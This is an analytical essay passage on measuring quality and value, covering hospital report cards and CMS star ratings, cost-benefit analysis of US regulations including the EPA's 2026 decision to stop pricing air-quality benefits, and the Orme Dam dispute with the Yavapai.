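On a report card that measures only deaths, a bypass patient who survives for 30 days and leaves hospital counts as a success even if the operation caused a stroke or kidney failure. Some report cards now include such complications. When Schneider and Epstein asked Pennsylvania's heart specialists about the state's guide, 78% said one of its most important limitations was that it measured only deaths. Leivaditis and colleagues add that deaths have become so rare in many heart operations that death rates no longer distinguish good surgeons from bad ones very well.

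Other losses are harder to count. Some patients would accept a high risk of dying for a chance to live without severe symptoms, and a good surgeon might agree to operate. If the patient dies, the report card records the death but not why the patient accepted the risk. Leivaditis and colleagues also worry that surgeons will avoid new techniques, whose early results are uncertain, and give trainees fewer difficult cases. The review supports these last two claims more with argument than with measurement.

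The people most obviously missing from the report cards are those who never had the operation. Some states have tried to protect the sickest patients by leaving them out of the published figures. These include heart attack patients in cardiogenic shock, whose hearts can't pump enough blood to keep their organs working. Leivaditis and colleagues report that this made doctors less reluctant to treat such patients, but a survey of cardiologists described in Beth Israel Deaconess Medical Center's *How do public 'report cards' affect physicians' treatment decisions?* (2018) found that some reluctance remained. The exclusion also means that the published rate no longer shows how well a hospital treats the excluded patients.

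Dranove and colleagues suggest reporting on everyone with an illness instead of everyone who has a particular operation. Pennsylvania later produced a report card of this kind for heart attacks. A heart attack patient stays in the hospital's figures even if a surgeon refuses to operate, so a death on the ward still counts.

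## One to five stars for a whole hospital

A patient who reads a report card on deaths can decide for herself how much survival matters compared with everything else she wants from a hospital. The Centers for Medicare & Medicaid Services (CMS), the federal agency that runs Medicare, has gone further since 2016 by combining dozens of measures into a single rating of one to five stars, which it publishes for most American hospitals.

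### From 52 measures to a star

The 2026 ratings draw on 52 measures, ranging from deaths within 30 days to how quiet patients found the hospital (CMS, *Overall Hospital Quality Star Ratings*, 2026). These measures have no common unit, so CMS standardises each result by converting it to the number of standard deviations the hospital is above or below the average. One standard deviation is roughly the typical gap between a hospital and the average. CMS reverses the sign for measures where a lower figure is better.

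CMS then sorts the measures into five groups, averages each group, and adds up the averages using fixed weights. The example below applies CMS's real weights to two invented hospitals.

| Group | Weight | Hospital A | Hospital B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mortality | 22% | 1.0 | 0.4 |
| Safety of care | 22% | −1.5 | 0.4 |
| Readmission | 22% | 1.0 | 0.4 |
| Patient experience | 22% | 1.0 | 0.4 |
| Timely and effective care | 12% | 1.0 | 0.4 |
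| Summary score | | 0.45 | 0.40 |

Hospital A has far more infections and complications than most, yet it scores higher than a hospital that is slightly above average in all five groups. Adding the group scores is a compensatory rule, so A's strength in four groups makes up for its weakness in the fifth.

Finally, CMS uses a clustering algorithm called k-means to divide the summary scores into five bands, with boundaries placed so that the scores within each band are as close together as possible. The top band gets five stars and the bottom band gets one. CMS clusters hospitals separately according to whether they have enough data in three, four or all five groups, so that small hospitals are compared mostly with each other. Of the 3,203 hospitals it rated in 2026, 385 got five stars and 204 got one.

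The published weights don't fully describe the trade-offs. Equal weights mean that one standard deviation of patient experience offsets one standard deviation of mortality. Suppose hospitals typically differ from the average by one death per hundred patients, and by eight patients per hundred who would recommend the hospital. If those were the only measures in their groups, eight more recommendations would offset one more death. Nobody at CMS would have chosen that rate, which depends only on how much hospitals differ on each measure.

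The weight of a single measure also depends on how many others are in its group. In 2025 the patient experience group had eight measures and 22% of the total weight, so communication with nurses made up 2.75% of the score at a hospital with complete data. In 2026 CMS split two of the eight and added five about outpatient surgery. The group's weight stayed the same, so communication with nurses fell to about 1.5%.

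CMS surveys patients about whether nurses listen and explain things, which people expect a formula to miss. It gives the patient experience group, which includes these answers, as much weight as mortality. This is evidence that formulas don't always neglect the human side of care.

### Ranking hospitals with random weights

Patients and family members consulted by CMS thought the weights somewhat arbitrary, according to CMS's *Summary of Technical Expert Panel (TEP)* (2023). Pollock, Ubl and colleagues (2025), in *Simulating the Overall Hospital Quality Star Ratings With Random Measure Weights*, tested how much the results depend on the weights. Using the 45 measures behind the 2024 ratings of 2,700 hospitals, they recomputed every summary score 100,000 times with new random weights that added up to 1, and recorded which hospitals scored in the top tenth each time.

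| 2024 rating | Hospitals | Average percentile over all runs | In the top tenth in at least half the runs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Five stars | 335 | 89 | 207 (61.8%) |
| Four stars | 727 | 70 | 34 (4.7%) |
| Three stars | 799 | 45 | 3 (0.4%) |
| Two stars | 572 | 25 | 0 |
| One star | 267 | 10 | 0 |

Of all the hospitals, 47.7% reached the top tenth at least once. Pollock and colleagues conclude that occasional excellence can be an artefact of the weights. No hospital was in the top tenth on half of the 45 individual measures. The best hospital reached it on 20, and the median hospital on three. A five-star rating therefore gives little indication of whether a hospital excels at any particular thing.

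The 47.7% sounds worse than it is, because one success in 100,000 tries was enough to count. The average percentiles are more reassuring, since hospitals with more stars did better on average even when the weights were random. The 61.8% also needs a baseline. If the weights had made no difference, the same 270 hospitals would have filled the top tenth in every run, and at least 65 of the 335 five-star hospitals would still have missed out. The top tenth also changed from year to year. Of the 244 hospitals that made it in at least half the runs, only 143 had done so on the previous year's data.

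Random weights are an odd substitute for disagreement between people. Some runs must have counted quietness more heavily than some kinds of death, and a hospital that reaches the top only in runs like those isn't one that people would really disagree about. The test also understates how much people's weights could differ. When a computer draws 45 weights at random, the high and low ones tend to even out within each group, so a run would hardly ever give half the total weight to deaths, though plenty of patients might want that. The simulation shows that the measures alone don't determine which hospitals are best, but it doesn't show how much the list would change between one sensible set of weights and another. Pollock and colleagues accept that weights based on expert judgement, patients' preferences or the relative harm of different outcomes may be better than random ones.

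### Rival ratings of the same hospitals

Real raters choose their measures and weights deliberately. In *Hospital Rating Organizations' Quality and Patient Safety Scores*, Badr, Nahle and colleagues (2024) compared Medicare's stars for 2,384 hospitals with the same hospitals' safety grades, from A to F, from the non-profit Leapfrog Group. If an A counts as five stars and an F as one, the two ratings differed for 70% of hospitals, and by two or more levels for 25.1%. Sixty-six five-star hospitals had a C from Leapfrog, and eight one-star hospitals had an A. The correlation between the ratings was 0.37, where 1 would mean that they put the hospitals in the same order and 0 that they were unrelated.

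Some of this disagreement was unavoidable, because Leapfrog gave an A to 29% of the hospitals and Medicare gave five stars to only 14%. But the two bodies disagreed only slightly less than they would have if each had handed out the same number of each grade at random. Random grades would have differed about 76% of the time, and by two or more levels about 35% of the time.

Leapfrog tries to measure only safety, and half of its grade depends on things like staffing and barcoding rather than on what happens to patients. But raters also disagree when they rate the same result, so their different purposes can't fully explain the disagreement. *U.S. News* and Healthgrades, a private company, both assess how many heart attack patients survive for 30 days, and they gave different ratings to 46.6% of the 1,928 hospitals that both had rated. Leapfrog and Healthgrades both record whether surgeons left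 an object, such as a sponge, inside a patient. Leapfrog listed 198 hospitals where this happened and Healthgrades listed 444, but only 164 were on both lists.

Badr and colleagues attribute such differences to the periods, patients and methods that each organisation uses. Changing the weights would not resolve them. Conflicting hospital ratings are therefore less helpful than conflicting business school rankings, which at least prompted applicants to ask what they wanted. A patient who sees five stars on one site and a C on another can't easily tell whether the raters disagree about what matters in a hospital or about how this one performed.

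### Three ways to make safety count for more

In July 2023, 748 hospitals ranked in the bottom quarter for safety, and 20 of them still had five stars. Like Hospital A, these 20 had done very well in the other measure groups. CMS's contractors asked a panel of experts, patients and hospital staff what to do about them.

One option was to raise the weight of safety to 30% and reduce the other weights in proportion. On the 2023 data, three of the 20 hospitals would have kept their five stars, while 233 hospitals across the country would have received a lower rating and 213 a higher one. Even with the heavier weight, high scores elsewhere can still offset poor safety. In the invented example, Hospital A falls to 0.25, below Hospital B, but if A's other scores rose from 1.0 to 1.5, its total would be 0.60, again above B's.

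The other options were to bar unsafe hospitals from five stars or to take one star from each of them. The panel didn't agree on any of the three. Several members thought patients would assume a five-star hospital was good at everything, and some wanted a limit for every group of measures. The contractors had found similar numbers of five-star hospitals in the worst quarter for mortality, but said CMS had asked them to put safety first.

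CMS adopted both of the stricter options, one after the other. CMS's *Calendar Year 2026 Hospital Outpatient Prospective Payment System (OPPS)* (2025) caps the 2026 rating at four stars for hospitals in the worst quarter for safety, provided they have results on at least three safety measures. Unlike a plain weighted sum, this sets a minimum safety standard, but only for earning five stars. The old trade-offs still apply between one star and four. CMS reports that the cap affected 15 hospitals, or 0.5% of those it rated.

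From 2027 a broader rule replaces the cap, and every hospital in the worst quarter for safety loses a star unless it has only one. HFMA's *In Medicare's latest hospital-focused rule, CMS pushes new proposals* (2025) reports CMS's estimate that, on 2024 data, this would have lowered the ratings of 459 out of 2,847 hospitals. The new rule affects many more hospitals than the cap did. It prevents those in the worst quarter from getting five stars, but otherwise only subtracts one star from their rating. An unsafe hospital that would have had five stars gets four, and still outranks a safe hospital with three. Two hospitals with almost identical safety scores can also end up a whole star apart if the boundary of the worst quarter falls between them.

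That boundary moves every year, so a quarter of hospitals will always fall below it on safety, however safe they all become. CMS concedes that a hospital could lose a star in a year when its performance improved, but argues that hospitals still have plenty of room to improve on every safety measure.

Chance is a bigger problem for small hospitals. One panel member described a hospital with 1.2 expected cases of *C. difficile*, a dangerous gut infection, given the patients it treats. A single case can make that hospital look dangerous, because its ratio of actual to expected infections is then about 0.8, twice the national average of 0.4.

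CMS exempts hospitals with fewer than three safety measures for this kind of reason, but by CMS's own counts the exemption covers 844 of the 3,203 rated hospitals. A hospital with no safety measures can still get five stars, because CMS redistributes the missing weight to the other groups of measures.

CMS doesn't tell patients on its website which hospitals the cap has affected, although anyone who can run its published code could work it out. A panel member had suggested showing the five groups in colour beside the stars, so that a hospital might appear mostly green but red for safety. That would warn patients about the weakness and let them decide how much it mattered.

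### What the stars leave out

A colour display could show only what CMS already measures. Pollock and colleagues note that the stars may leave out things that matter to patients, such as long-term survival, what patients can do after treatment, and whether hospitals treat different groups fairly. Complications from a hip replacement count against the hospital's safety score, but the stars don't reflect whether the patient can climb stairs a year later. Being able to do so may be why she had the operation, and somebody could find out by asking her. Members of the expert panel also found that emotional safety and workforce stability were missing.

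In the same rule that introduced the safety cap, CMS removed three measures from its outpatient reporting programme, one on hospitals' commitment to health equity and two on screening patients for social needs. It also asked the public how it might measure well-being, including happiness, social connection and purpose.

There is less evidence here than in heart surgery that hospitals neglect what the rating omits. Badr and colleagues cite a study of three Dutch teaching hospitals, where rankings led managers to buy information systems and train staff to record the indicators, even though the managers doubted that rankings improved care. This work took time and money, but that doesn't show that patients were worse off. Neither Badr and colleagues nor Pollock and colleagues looked for the kind of patient selection that followed the surgeons' report cards.

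The best defence of the stars is that patients need some kind of summary. CMS collects more than 150 measures of hospital quality, and few people will compare them all before an operation. Without a summary they would probably fall back on a hospital's reputation, which can owe more to its research or its age than to its infection rate. (*U.S. News* builds reputation into its own ratings by surveying doctors.)

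Pollock and colleagues' results support this defence for broad comparisons. Someone who picks a five-star hospital over a one-star hospital is choosing the better one on most weightings of the measures. The stars are much less useful for choosing between four and five, or for finding the right hospital for a particular operation. Of the 333 five-star hospitals that Badr and colleagues studied, 72 were not rated high-performing by *U.S. News* for any condition or procedure, while 25 of the 171 one-star hospitals were rated high-performing for more than five. Large hospitals treat more conditions and so have more chances to do well on one, but a patient who needs a new hip would still learn more from a hospital's hip results than from its stars.

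## Cost-benefit analysis of government regulations

CMS's formula set by accident how many satisfied patients make up for one death. American agencies that write major safety or pollution rules have to be more open about such trade-offs. In 1981 President Reagan required them to compare a rule's benefits with its costs, in dollars as far as possible, and to send the analysis to the White House's Office of Management and Budget (OMB). Presidents of both parties have kept the system.

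Costs are usually easier to estimate than benefits, because the filters and cameras that companies buy have market prices. A lower risk of dying from soot has no market price, so economists estimate people's willingness to pay for it, meaning the most money they would give up to have it.

### The price of a small risk

Suppose people would pay $10 each, on average, to cut their risk of dying by 1 in 100,000. A group of 100,000 would pay $1 million between them, and the cut would prevent about one death in the group. Economists call that $1 million the value of a statistical life:

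value of a statistical life = willingness to pay / reduction in risk

The example comes from *How the US Environmental Protection Agency Got It Wrong About Monetizing Benefits*, a report from Resources for the Future, an environmental economics institute. The official figure is much higher. The Department of Transportation's *Departmental Guidance on Valuation of a Statistical Life in Economic Analysis* (2021), which the department updates for inflation and rising incomes, puts it at $14.2 million for 2025, up from $9.1 million for 2012. At that rate, people would pay $142 to avoid a 1-in-100,000 risk of death. Economists infer these amounts from surveys and from everyday choices, such as what people pay for a safer car. If a job adds a 1-in-10,000 chance of death each year and pays an extra $1,420 a year for that risk, it also implies a value of $14.2 million.

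The term "value of a statistical life" is misleading. Someone who would pay $142 to avoid a 1-in-100,000 risk of death would not sell their life for $14.2 million, and the method doesn't assume they would. Raz's point that people refuse to trade some goods therefore has less force here than it first seems to, because most people accept small risks for money or convenience without feeling that they have betrayed anything.

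The average hides differences, though. It treats a risk that a roofer accepts for higher wages like one that a power station imposes on a child with asthma. Because willingness to pay also rises with income, agencies apply one figure to everyone to avoid valuing rich people's safety more highly. In 2024 the Consumer Product Safety Commission tried to allow for age by doubling the figure for people under 18. It dropped the idea in February 2026, according to PolicyRisk's *Kids' Lives No Longer Double-Worth*.

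Many benefits arrive years after the costs, and analysts discount them to a present value:

present value = B / (1 + r)^t

Here B is the benefit, t is the number of years until it arrives, and r is the annual discount rate. If preventing a death is worth $14.2 million, preventing one 30 years from now is worth $7.8 million today at a rate of 2%, $5.9 million at 3% and $1.9 million at 7%.

OMB's Circular A-4 tells agencies which discount rates to use. The 2003 version told them to use both 3% and 7%. In November 2023 OMB replaced it with a version that had a default rate of 2% and recommended distributional weights, which count a dollar for more when it goes to a poorer person (*Comparing the Draft and Final Circular A-4*). In January 2025 an executive order, *Unleashing Prosperity Through Deregulation* (2025), directed OMB to revoke the new version and reinstate the old one. The 2003 version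 is therefore in force again, and the Environmental Protection Agency used its two rates in a January 2026 analysis of gas turbines (EPA, 2026).

The return to the 2003 version affects how agencies treat fairness as well as the future. Distributional weights would have made the total reflect who gains and who loses. Agencies instead describe this separately.

### Benefits outside the total

An unquantified benefit is an effect that a cost-benefit analysis describes in words but doesn't count in its totals. The executive orders have always allowed for such benefits. President Clinton's 1993 order, which still governs the process, directs agencies to consider effects that are "difficult to quantify, but nevertheless essential to consider". President Obama's Executive Order 13563 (2011) allows them to consider values including "equity, human dignity, fairness, and distributive impacts".

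Officials who are allowed to consider dignity still don't know how much of it justifies a given cost, and the experiments on quantification fixation suggest that they will give it less weight if it is described in words while other effects are listed in dollars. Break-even analysis is one way to relate an unpriced good to the dollar figures. The agency calculates how much the good would have to be worth for the rule to pass, without estimating what it is actually worth.

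Suppose a rule will cost $150 million and prevent 10 deaths, each of which the agency values at $13 million. Those benefits total $130 million, $20 million less than the cost. The rule will also spare 100,000 people a regular humiliation that nobody has priced. Its benefits cover its cost only if that relief is worth at least $20 million, or $200 per person. The agency can then ask whether $200 per person is reasonable, which is easier than deciding what dignity is worth.

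The threshold depends heavily on the values assigned to the priced benefits. If the agency valued each death at $14.2 million, the gap would shrink to $8 million, or $80 per person. Presentation also affects how large the threshold seems. If each person would have suffered the humiliation 500 times, $200 per person is 40 cents each time, which sounds cheap, although the total is the same.

The Department of Justice used this reasoning in 2010, when it required more clear space around toilets in new single-user bathrooms. The extra space lets wheelchair users move onto the toilet from the side, often without help. The benefits that the department could price, such as time saved, were smaller than the building costs. It argued that wheelchair users would also gain safety and independence, and avoid "stigma and humiliation". To make up the difference, these gains had to be worth about five cents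 or about $2.20 a visit, depending on which way the door opened.

Hardly anyone would say that avoiding humiliation is worth less than five cents. The larger figure is more debatable, and the department relied on its own judgement that the benefits were big enough. It could have surveyed wheelchair users, but some might have objected to being asked what they would pay for this privacy, since most people get it without being asked.

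Two years later, the same department used break-even analysis differently, in its standards for preventing rape in prisons. This time it put a price on rape, several hundred thousand dollars for each adult victim of the most serious abuse, but it didn't know how many assaults the standards would prevent. Full compliance would cost about $470 million a year, and the department estimated that about 200,000 people were sexually abused in custody each year. The benefits would cover the costs if the standards spared fewer than 2,000 of them, or less than 1%. The department also discussed dignity and fairness, but it hardly needed them to justify the standards.

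Dignity and grief mattered more in the 2014 rule that required rear-view cameras in new cars. The government expected the cameras to save between 58 and 69 lives a year once every car had one. It put the annual cost at $546 million to $620 million and the priced benefits at $265 million to $396 million. If the whole shortfall is spread over the deaths avoided, the unpriced benefits must be worth between $2 million and $6 million per death for the rule to break even. Many of the victims are small children, and the driver is often a parent, so the regulators could reasonably say that the standard figure left out part of the harm.

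However, Congress had already required this rule in a 2008 law named after a two-year-old whose father had reversed over him. Because the decision to regulate came before the analysis, the camera rule is weak evidence that unpriced benefits can lead an agency to regulate when it is free not to.

### How much the words count

Cost-benefit analyses of regulations often leave some benefits unquantified. In *The Problem of Unquantified Benefits* (2019), the legal scholar Amy Sinden examined 45 major EPA rules from 2002 to 2015. In about four fifths of the analyses, the agency left at least one kind of benefit that it called important, significant or substantial out of the total because it lacked data.

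This shows how often agencies leave benefits out, but not how often the omission changes a rule. To learn that, we would need to know what the agency would have decided if it had priced the missing benefits. The long dispute over the EPA's mercury rule comes fairly close to showing this, because the agency had prices for some of the rule's benefits but not for others.

In 2012 the EPA decided to limit mercury and other toxic pollutants from power stations. *Debate Erupts Over EPA Cost-Benefits Math* (2026), an account of the legal background by the law firm Arnold & Porter, gives the agency's figures.

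| Effect of the rule | Value per year |
|---|---|
| Cost | nearly $10 billion |
| Benefits of cutting toxic pollutants | $4 million to $6 million |
| Benefits of cutting fine particles at the same time | $37 billion to $90 billion |

The figure in the second row looks very small for a group of pollutants that can cause cancer and birth defects because it covered only one effect, the IQ points that children lose when their mothers eat contaminated freshwater fish during pregnancy. The EPA described the other effects in words.

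In 2015 the Supreme Court ruled that the EPA should have considered cost before deciding to regulate. Justice Scalia wrote that it was hardly rational to impose billions of dollars in costs "in return for a few dollars in health or environmental benefits". That description fits this rule only if one ignores the benefits of reducing fine particles and assigns almost no value to the effects the EPA described without pricing. Still, the Court did not require the agency to put a dollar value on every effect, and let it decide how to account for cost.

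The EPA then defended the mercury rule partly by comparing its cost with the $37 billion to $90 billion in estimated benefits, which relied on the dollar value of reducing soot, which the same equipment also removed. This made the rule vulnerable when the first Trump administration argued that side benefits shouldn't count towards a rule's net benefits. If the other harms of mercury had been given a dollar value, critics would have found it harder to present the rule as costing $10 billion for a few million dollars in health benefits.

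### The EPA stops pricing cleaner air

In January 2026 the EPA also said it would stop putting a money value on the benefits of reducing ozone and fine particles (PM2.5, which measure no more than 2.5 micrometres across), but would "continue to quantify the emissions" until it had enough confidence in its models. It announced the change in its analysis of a rule on new gas turbines, which mostly generate electricity. Turbines emit nitrogen oxides, which help to form both pollutants. Studies link both to asthma and early death.

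EPA gave several reasons. It said that single dollar figures had given the public "a false sense of precision", and that the air had become cleaner and the effects of small amounts of pollution were harder to estimate. The agency often multiplied tons of pollution by a national average benefit per ton, although a ton released near a city does more harm than one released far from people. It also questioned whether to count health gains in places that already meet the national air quality standards, and noted that reductions in fine particles and ozone had accounted for most of the dollar benefits of many rules aimed at other pollutants.

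The objection to national averages is fair, and it is a reason to produce better regional estimates rather than none. Resources for the Future replied that the EPA had published ranges and sensitivity tests for decades, and that scientific reviewers had repeatedly approved its methods. The national standard is a policy judgement about acceptable risk, and most experts think pollution below it still causes harm. On side benefits, the institute's economists argue that a prevented death counts the same whichever pollutant the rule targeted.

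They also pointed out that the EPA had applied its doubts only to the benefits. Costs are uncertain too, since nobody can foresee how cheaply companies will learn to comply, but the turbine analysis covered cost uncertainty in about six lines and kept the dollar figures for costs. At a 3% discount rate, the main results were as follows.

| Effect of the turbine rule | How the EPA reported it |
|---|---|
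| Cost of tighter limits on some turbines | $19.4 million |
| Savings from looser limits on large, efficient turbines | $53.2 million to $106 million |
| Nitrogen oxides in 2032 | 15 to 296 tons less |
| Ammonia in 2032, which can also form fine particles | up to about 54 tons more |
| Asthma attacks, hospital visits, early deaths | in words |

Readers can tell from the agency's analysis that the rule saves money, but not whether it is good for people's lungs. The yearly figures for 2027 to 2032 add up to anything from a 765-ton decrease in nitrogen oxide emissions to a 220-ton increase. The agency also counts 30 years of fuel savings for each efficient turbine but counts emissions only through 2032, even though those turbines will keep emitting more nitrogen oxides after that than the less efficient ones companies would otherwise have built.

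By 2032 the tighter limits will have cost about $23 million before discounting and removed about 1,750 tons of nitrogen oxides. That is roughly $13,000 per ton, though the true figure is lower because the equipment will keep working after 2032. To break even, removing a ton must produce health benefits worth at least as much as it costs. Checking this requires an estimate of how a ton affects people's health, which the EPA had stopped providing along with the dollar value of the benefits.

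An EPA spokesperson told ABC News (2026) that not pricing a health effect was different from not considering or valuing it. The agency's administrator, Lee Zeldin, said that it would still consider lives saved when setting limits. Arnold & Porter likewise asks how much it matters whether the EPA reports avoided deaths in dollars or as deaths. The turbine analysis did neither. It counted only tons of pollution, so the question would be a good one only for an analysis that had counted deaths.

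The EPA's decision to stop putting a dollar value on health benefits may not be why it weakened the turbine rule. The Sabin Center for Climate Change Law's *EPA Weakens New Source Performance Standards for Stationary Combustion and Gas Turbines* notes that the final rule cuts emissions by much less than the Biden administration proposed. *EPA moves to stop considering economic benefits of cleaner air* reports that a 2024 analysis had valued the health benefits at $27 million to $92 million a year. But the Trump administration wanted fewer regulations anyway, and may have dropped the dollar value because it had already decided to loosen the rule. The law also requires the EPA to base turbine limits on the best available technology, taking its cost into account, without weighing that cost against the dollar value of health benefits.

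Most of the Clean Air Act works without weighing costs against benefits, Arnold & Porter point out. The EPA may not consider cost when it sets national standards for common pollutants, so savings to industry cannot justify a weaker standard. In 2024 the EPA tightened the standard for fine particles from 12 to 9 micrograms per cubic metre, and advertised the change as worth up to $77 in health benefits for every dollar spent. The Trump administration later tried to have the new standard revoked, but a federal appeals court refused in June 2026, as King (2026) reports in *DC Circuit rebuffs Trump bid to revoke Biden soot rule*. The $77 estimate had helped promote the standard to the public, but the standard had never legally depended on it. Lawrence (2026) reports in *EPA’s tougher soot standard upheld in court* that disputes over implementing the standard continue.

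In September 2026 the EPA repealed its greenhouse gas limits for power stations, which had also reduced ordinary air pollution. Resources for the Future's *Losing the Endangerment Finding*, published that November, estimates that the lost health benefits alone are worth more than twice the savings the EPA expects. The institute expects the repeal, together with finished and proposed changes to vehicle standards, to cause 95,000 early deaths between 2032 and 2050. These projections come from critics of the EPA's decision and depend on forecasts of electricity demand and car sales over decades. But if they are even half right, someone who looked only at the savings would mistake a large loss, or at best a break-even result, for a gain.

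The EPA says it will price these benefits again once its updated models meet "rigorous" standards, according to Axios' *The fallout from EPA's pollution shift* (2026). The US Chamber of Commerce, a business lobby, supported the change. Some legal experts think the change could backfire, because an agency may struggle to justify removing a pollution limit if it can't say what the limit was worth, according to OrthoAtlanta's *EPA May Stop Assessing Health Benefits When Setting Air Pollution Rules* (2026).

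### The argument over *Priceless*

In 1985, when the Reagan administration's demands for cost-benefit analysis threatened workplace safety rules, *The Washington Post* asked "What's a Life Worth?" Critics at the time disliked seeing a price put on life. Many critics now want that price restored, after the change that *The New York Times* reported under the headline "Trump's E.P.A. Has Put a Value on Human Life: Zero Dollars".

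The economist Frank Ackerman and the legal scholar Lisa Heinzerling made the fullest case against such prices in *Priceless* (2004). They argue that health and nature are not commodities, and that what people pay as shoppers is a poor guide to what they want as citizens. (Willingness to pay also yields no figure for people who would refuse any sum, as the Yavapai did over the Orme Dam.) A company that exposes its neighbours to poison wrongs them, which a table of gains and losses can't show. Discounting makes deaths in the distant future look trivial, and decision-makers tend to ignore whatever analysts can't price.

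In 2005, Ackerman and Heinzerling, with Rachel Massey, also tested their view by asking what cost-benefit analysis would have recommended for three past decisions that now look wise: removing lead from petrol in the 1970s, keeping dams out of the Grand Canyon in the 1960s, and limiting workers' exposure to vinyl chloride in 1974. They concluded that it would probably have opposed all three, given what analysts knew at the time. The cases show that the method can fail when the science is new and the benefits haven't yet been quantified, but they can't show how often it fails, because the critics chose the cases themselves.

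Cass Sunstein, the legal scholar who ran White House regulatory review from 2009 to 2012, draws the opposite lesson. People worry about vivid dangers and overlook dull ones, and he wrote in *The Cost-Benefit State* (2002) that cost-benefit analysis can "focus attention on neglected problems". He also argues that refusing to price a life doesn't avoid the trade-off, since any limit short of zero pollution accepts some deaths to save money. If officials treat unpriced goods as worth nothing, pricing those goods may protect them.

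The removal of lead from petrol also supports Sunstein. In 1985 the EPA compared the costs and benefits of removing most of the remaining lead, and found the benefits far larger. The Reagan administration, which was not seeking new regulations, went ahead. The acid rain programme of 1990 supports him as well. Its main purpose was to protect lakes, but more than 95% of its measured benefits came from better human health, mostly because there were fewer fine particles in the air. Measurement revealed a good that the programme's designers had barely considered. The lakes' tiny share of the benefits may reflect their value, or it may just mean that economists find it harder to put a price on a lake than on a death.

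Despite their titles, both sides think that a benefit with no dollar value tends to be treated as worthless when the costs are in dollars. Sunstein would put dollar values on more of the benefits, while Ackerman and Heinzerling would stop making decisions by comparing totals. The EPA did neither in 2026. It stopped assigning dollar values to the benefits but kept them for the costs, the same mixed format that distorted people's choices in the promotion experiment.

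The Clean Air Act shows how the critics' alternative to cost-benefit analysis can work. Emissions of common pollutants fell by 78% between 1970 and 2020 under a law that mostly forbids regulators to compare costs with priced health benefits or does not require them to. Economists have concluded that the benefits greatly exceeded the costs, but reaching that conclusion required pricing the benefits afterwards.

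The same law also contains the worst example for critics of cost-benefit analysis. For hazardous pollutants such as carcinogens, Congress originally told the EPA to protect health with an "ample margin of safety". For many of these chemicals, only a limit of zero seemed to satisfy this, which would have meant closing factories. The agency mostly did nothing, issuing only eight standards in the 20 years to 1990. Congress then listed the pollutants itself and told the EPA to base its limits on what the cleanest plants in each industry had already achieved.

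## The Orme Dam and the Yavapai: refusing a price

Refusing to weigh health against cost did little to control toxic chemicals, but in Arizona a few hundred people refused the government's money for their land and kept the land.

From the 1940s the Bureau of Reclamation wanted to build a dam where the Salt and Verde rivers meet, east of Phoenix. The Orme Dam would store water from the Colorado River and protect the city from floods, but its reservoir would cover much of the Fort McDowell reservation, home to a community of Yavapai Indians. Wendy Espeland's *The Struggle for Water* (1998) is the fullest account of the dispute. Before she studied law schools, Espeland worked for a year as a social analyst on the Bureau's study of the dam. She saw the scoring firsthand, though her sympathies are plainly with the Yavapai.

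### The land and the money

The reservation covered about 24,000 acres, and Cooper (2020) estimates in *Waters Resist* that the Yavapai would have lost 12,000 to 15,000 of them. About 350 people would have had to move. The water would sometimes have covered the tribal cemetery. Planners considered digging up the graves, turning the cemetery into an island, or covering it with concrete and putting up a marker tall enough to show above the water, according to *Orme dam and the Yavapai* (The Christian Science Monitor, October 1981).

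The government had moved these families before. In the winter of 1875 soldiers marched about 1,400 Indians, most of them Yavapai, some 200 miles to an Apache reservation, and many died on the way. A small group later returned, and in 1903 President Theodore Roosevelt gave them Fort McDowell and promised that nobody would bother them again.

*43 USC 1522* directed the Secretary of the Interior to offer the fair market value of the land and help with the cost of relocation. The market value was about $33 million in 1973, or $75,000 per person, and would have doubled by 1981. The Bureau also proposed to give the Yavapai 2,500 acres nearby. The government never made a formal offer because it hadn't finally decided to build the dam, but the campaigning group Cultural Survival reported that the Yavapai had already rejected the dam in a 1976 referendum. One elder, Hiawatha Hood, said, "You could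 fill this whole room with money and I'd still want land."

### Engineers and planners

Espeland divides the Bureau's staff into an Old Guard and a New Guard. The Old Guard were engineers who had promoted the dam for decades and thought its technical merits would eventually win the argument. The New Guard were planners, sociologists, biologists and decision experts. The Bureau had hired them because of the National Environmental Policy Act of 1969, which made federal agencies publish an environmental impact statement before any major project and compare a range of alternatives, including doing nothing.

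The new staff had to settle a bitter dispute inside an agency that disliked the law they were there to carry out. They turned to formal decision models, hoping to make the Bureau's choices more rigorous and more democratic. The law didn't require them to put every effect on a common scale, but they chose to, partly because a published procedure would be easier to defend in court and to a public that no longer trusted the Bureau. This fits Porter's account of why institutions adopt numbers.

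Both groups misunderstood the Yavapai. In a review of Espeland's *The Struggle for Water*, the sociologist Frank Dobbin (1999) describes engineers who kept repeating the dam's benefits to people who weren't interested in them. The New Guard took "not for sale" to mean that the Yavapai were holding out for more money.

### How the study scored a forced move

In 1978, the New Guard began a three-year study of Orme and its alternatives. Espeland (1994), in *Legally Mediated Identity*, explains how the study turned different kinds of value into numbers. A cost-benefit analysis expressed the economic effects in dollars. A survey of public values converted people's preferences into a score. A "Social Well Being Account" rated and weighted each plan's social effects, from fewer floods to the relocation of the Yavapai and a few other residents, and combined them into one figure.

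The analysts accounted for the Yavapai's attachment to Fort McDowell by giving the importance of the land a large weight, which they justified with a short history of the earlier removals. But that history appeared only in a report that few people saw. The summary simply listed Indian relocations beside non-Indian relocations, each with its weight.

Espeland's complaint is therefore mostly about the form the attachment took, since the planners had neither omitted it nor obviously given it too little weight. Part of the problem is mathematical. The difference between two plans' weighted sums is

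w1(a1 − b1) + w2(a2 − b2) + ... + wn(an − bn)

so anything that is the same under both plans drops out. The march of 1875 had happened whichever dam the Bureau built. It could affect the result only by raising the weight on the land, and Espeland thinks that a number raised for this reason would tell a reader almost nothing about why the land mattered.

Espeland is less convincing about promises. One Yavapai man asked where in all the studies it said that "You shouldn't break a promise". Espeland replies that the method compared predicted future conditions, and that the wrongness of breaking a promise isn't a future condition. But the Orme plan would have broken Roosevelt's promise and the main alternatives would have kept it, so the planners could have recorded that difference in a yes-or-no row and still compared the plans. They could also have shown who would gain and who would lose from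 each plan, which Espeland says the procedure also left out.

### What the procedure did for the Yavapai

For about 30 years before the new law took effect, the Bureau produced studies of the Orme Dam that never mentioned the Yavapai. Its first impact statement on the wider water project, in 1972, also left them out. In 1976 the Bureau first analysed how the dam would affect them, and its consultants argued that a tribe that had survived several forced moves would probably survive another. The argument outraged the Yavapai and their supporters and helped to organise the opposition.

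The later study was much better. It found that relocation would have an "extraordinary and severe impact on the community", with more illness, deaths, alcohol and drug abuse, divorce and child abuse. It also compared Orme with alternatives, including the New Waddell Dam, planned for an uninhabited stretch of another river. The Christian Science Monitor reports the main results.

| | Orme plan | New Waddell plan |
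|---|---|---|
| Cost | $764 million | $746 million |
| Flood protection and water storage | essentially the same | essentially the same |
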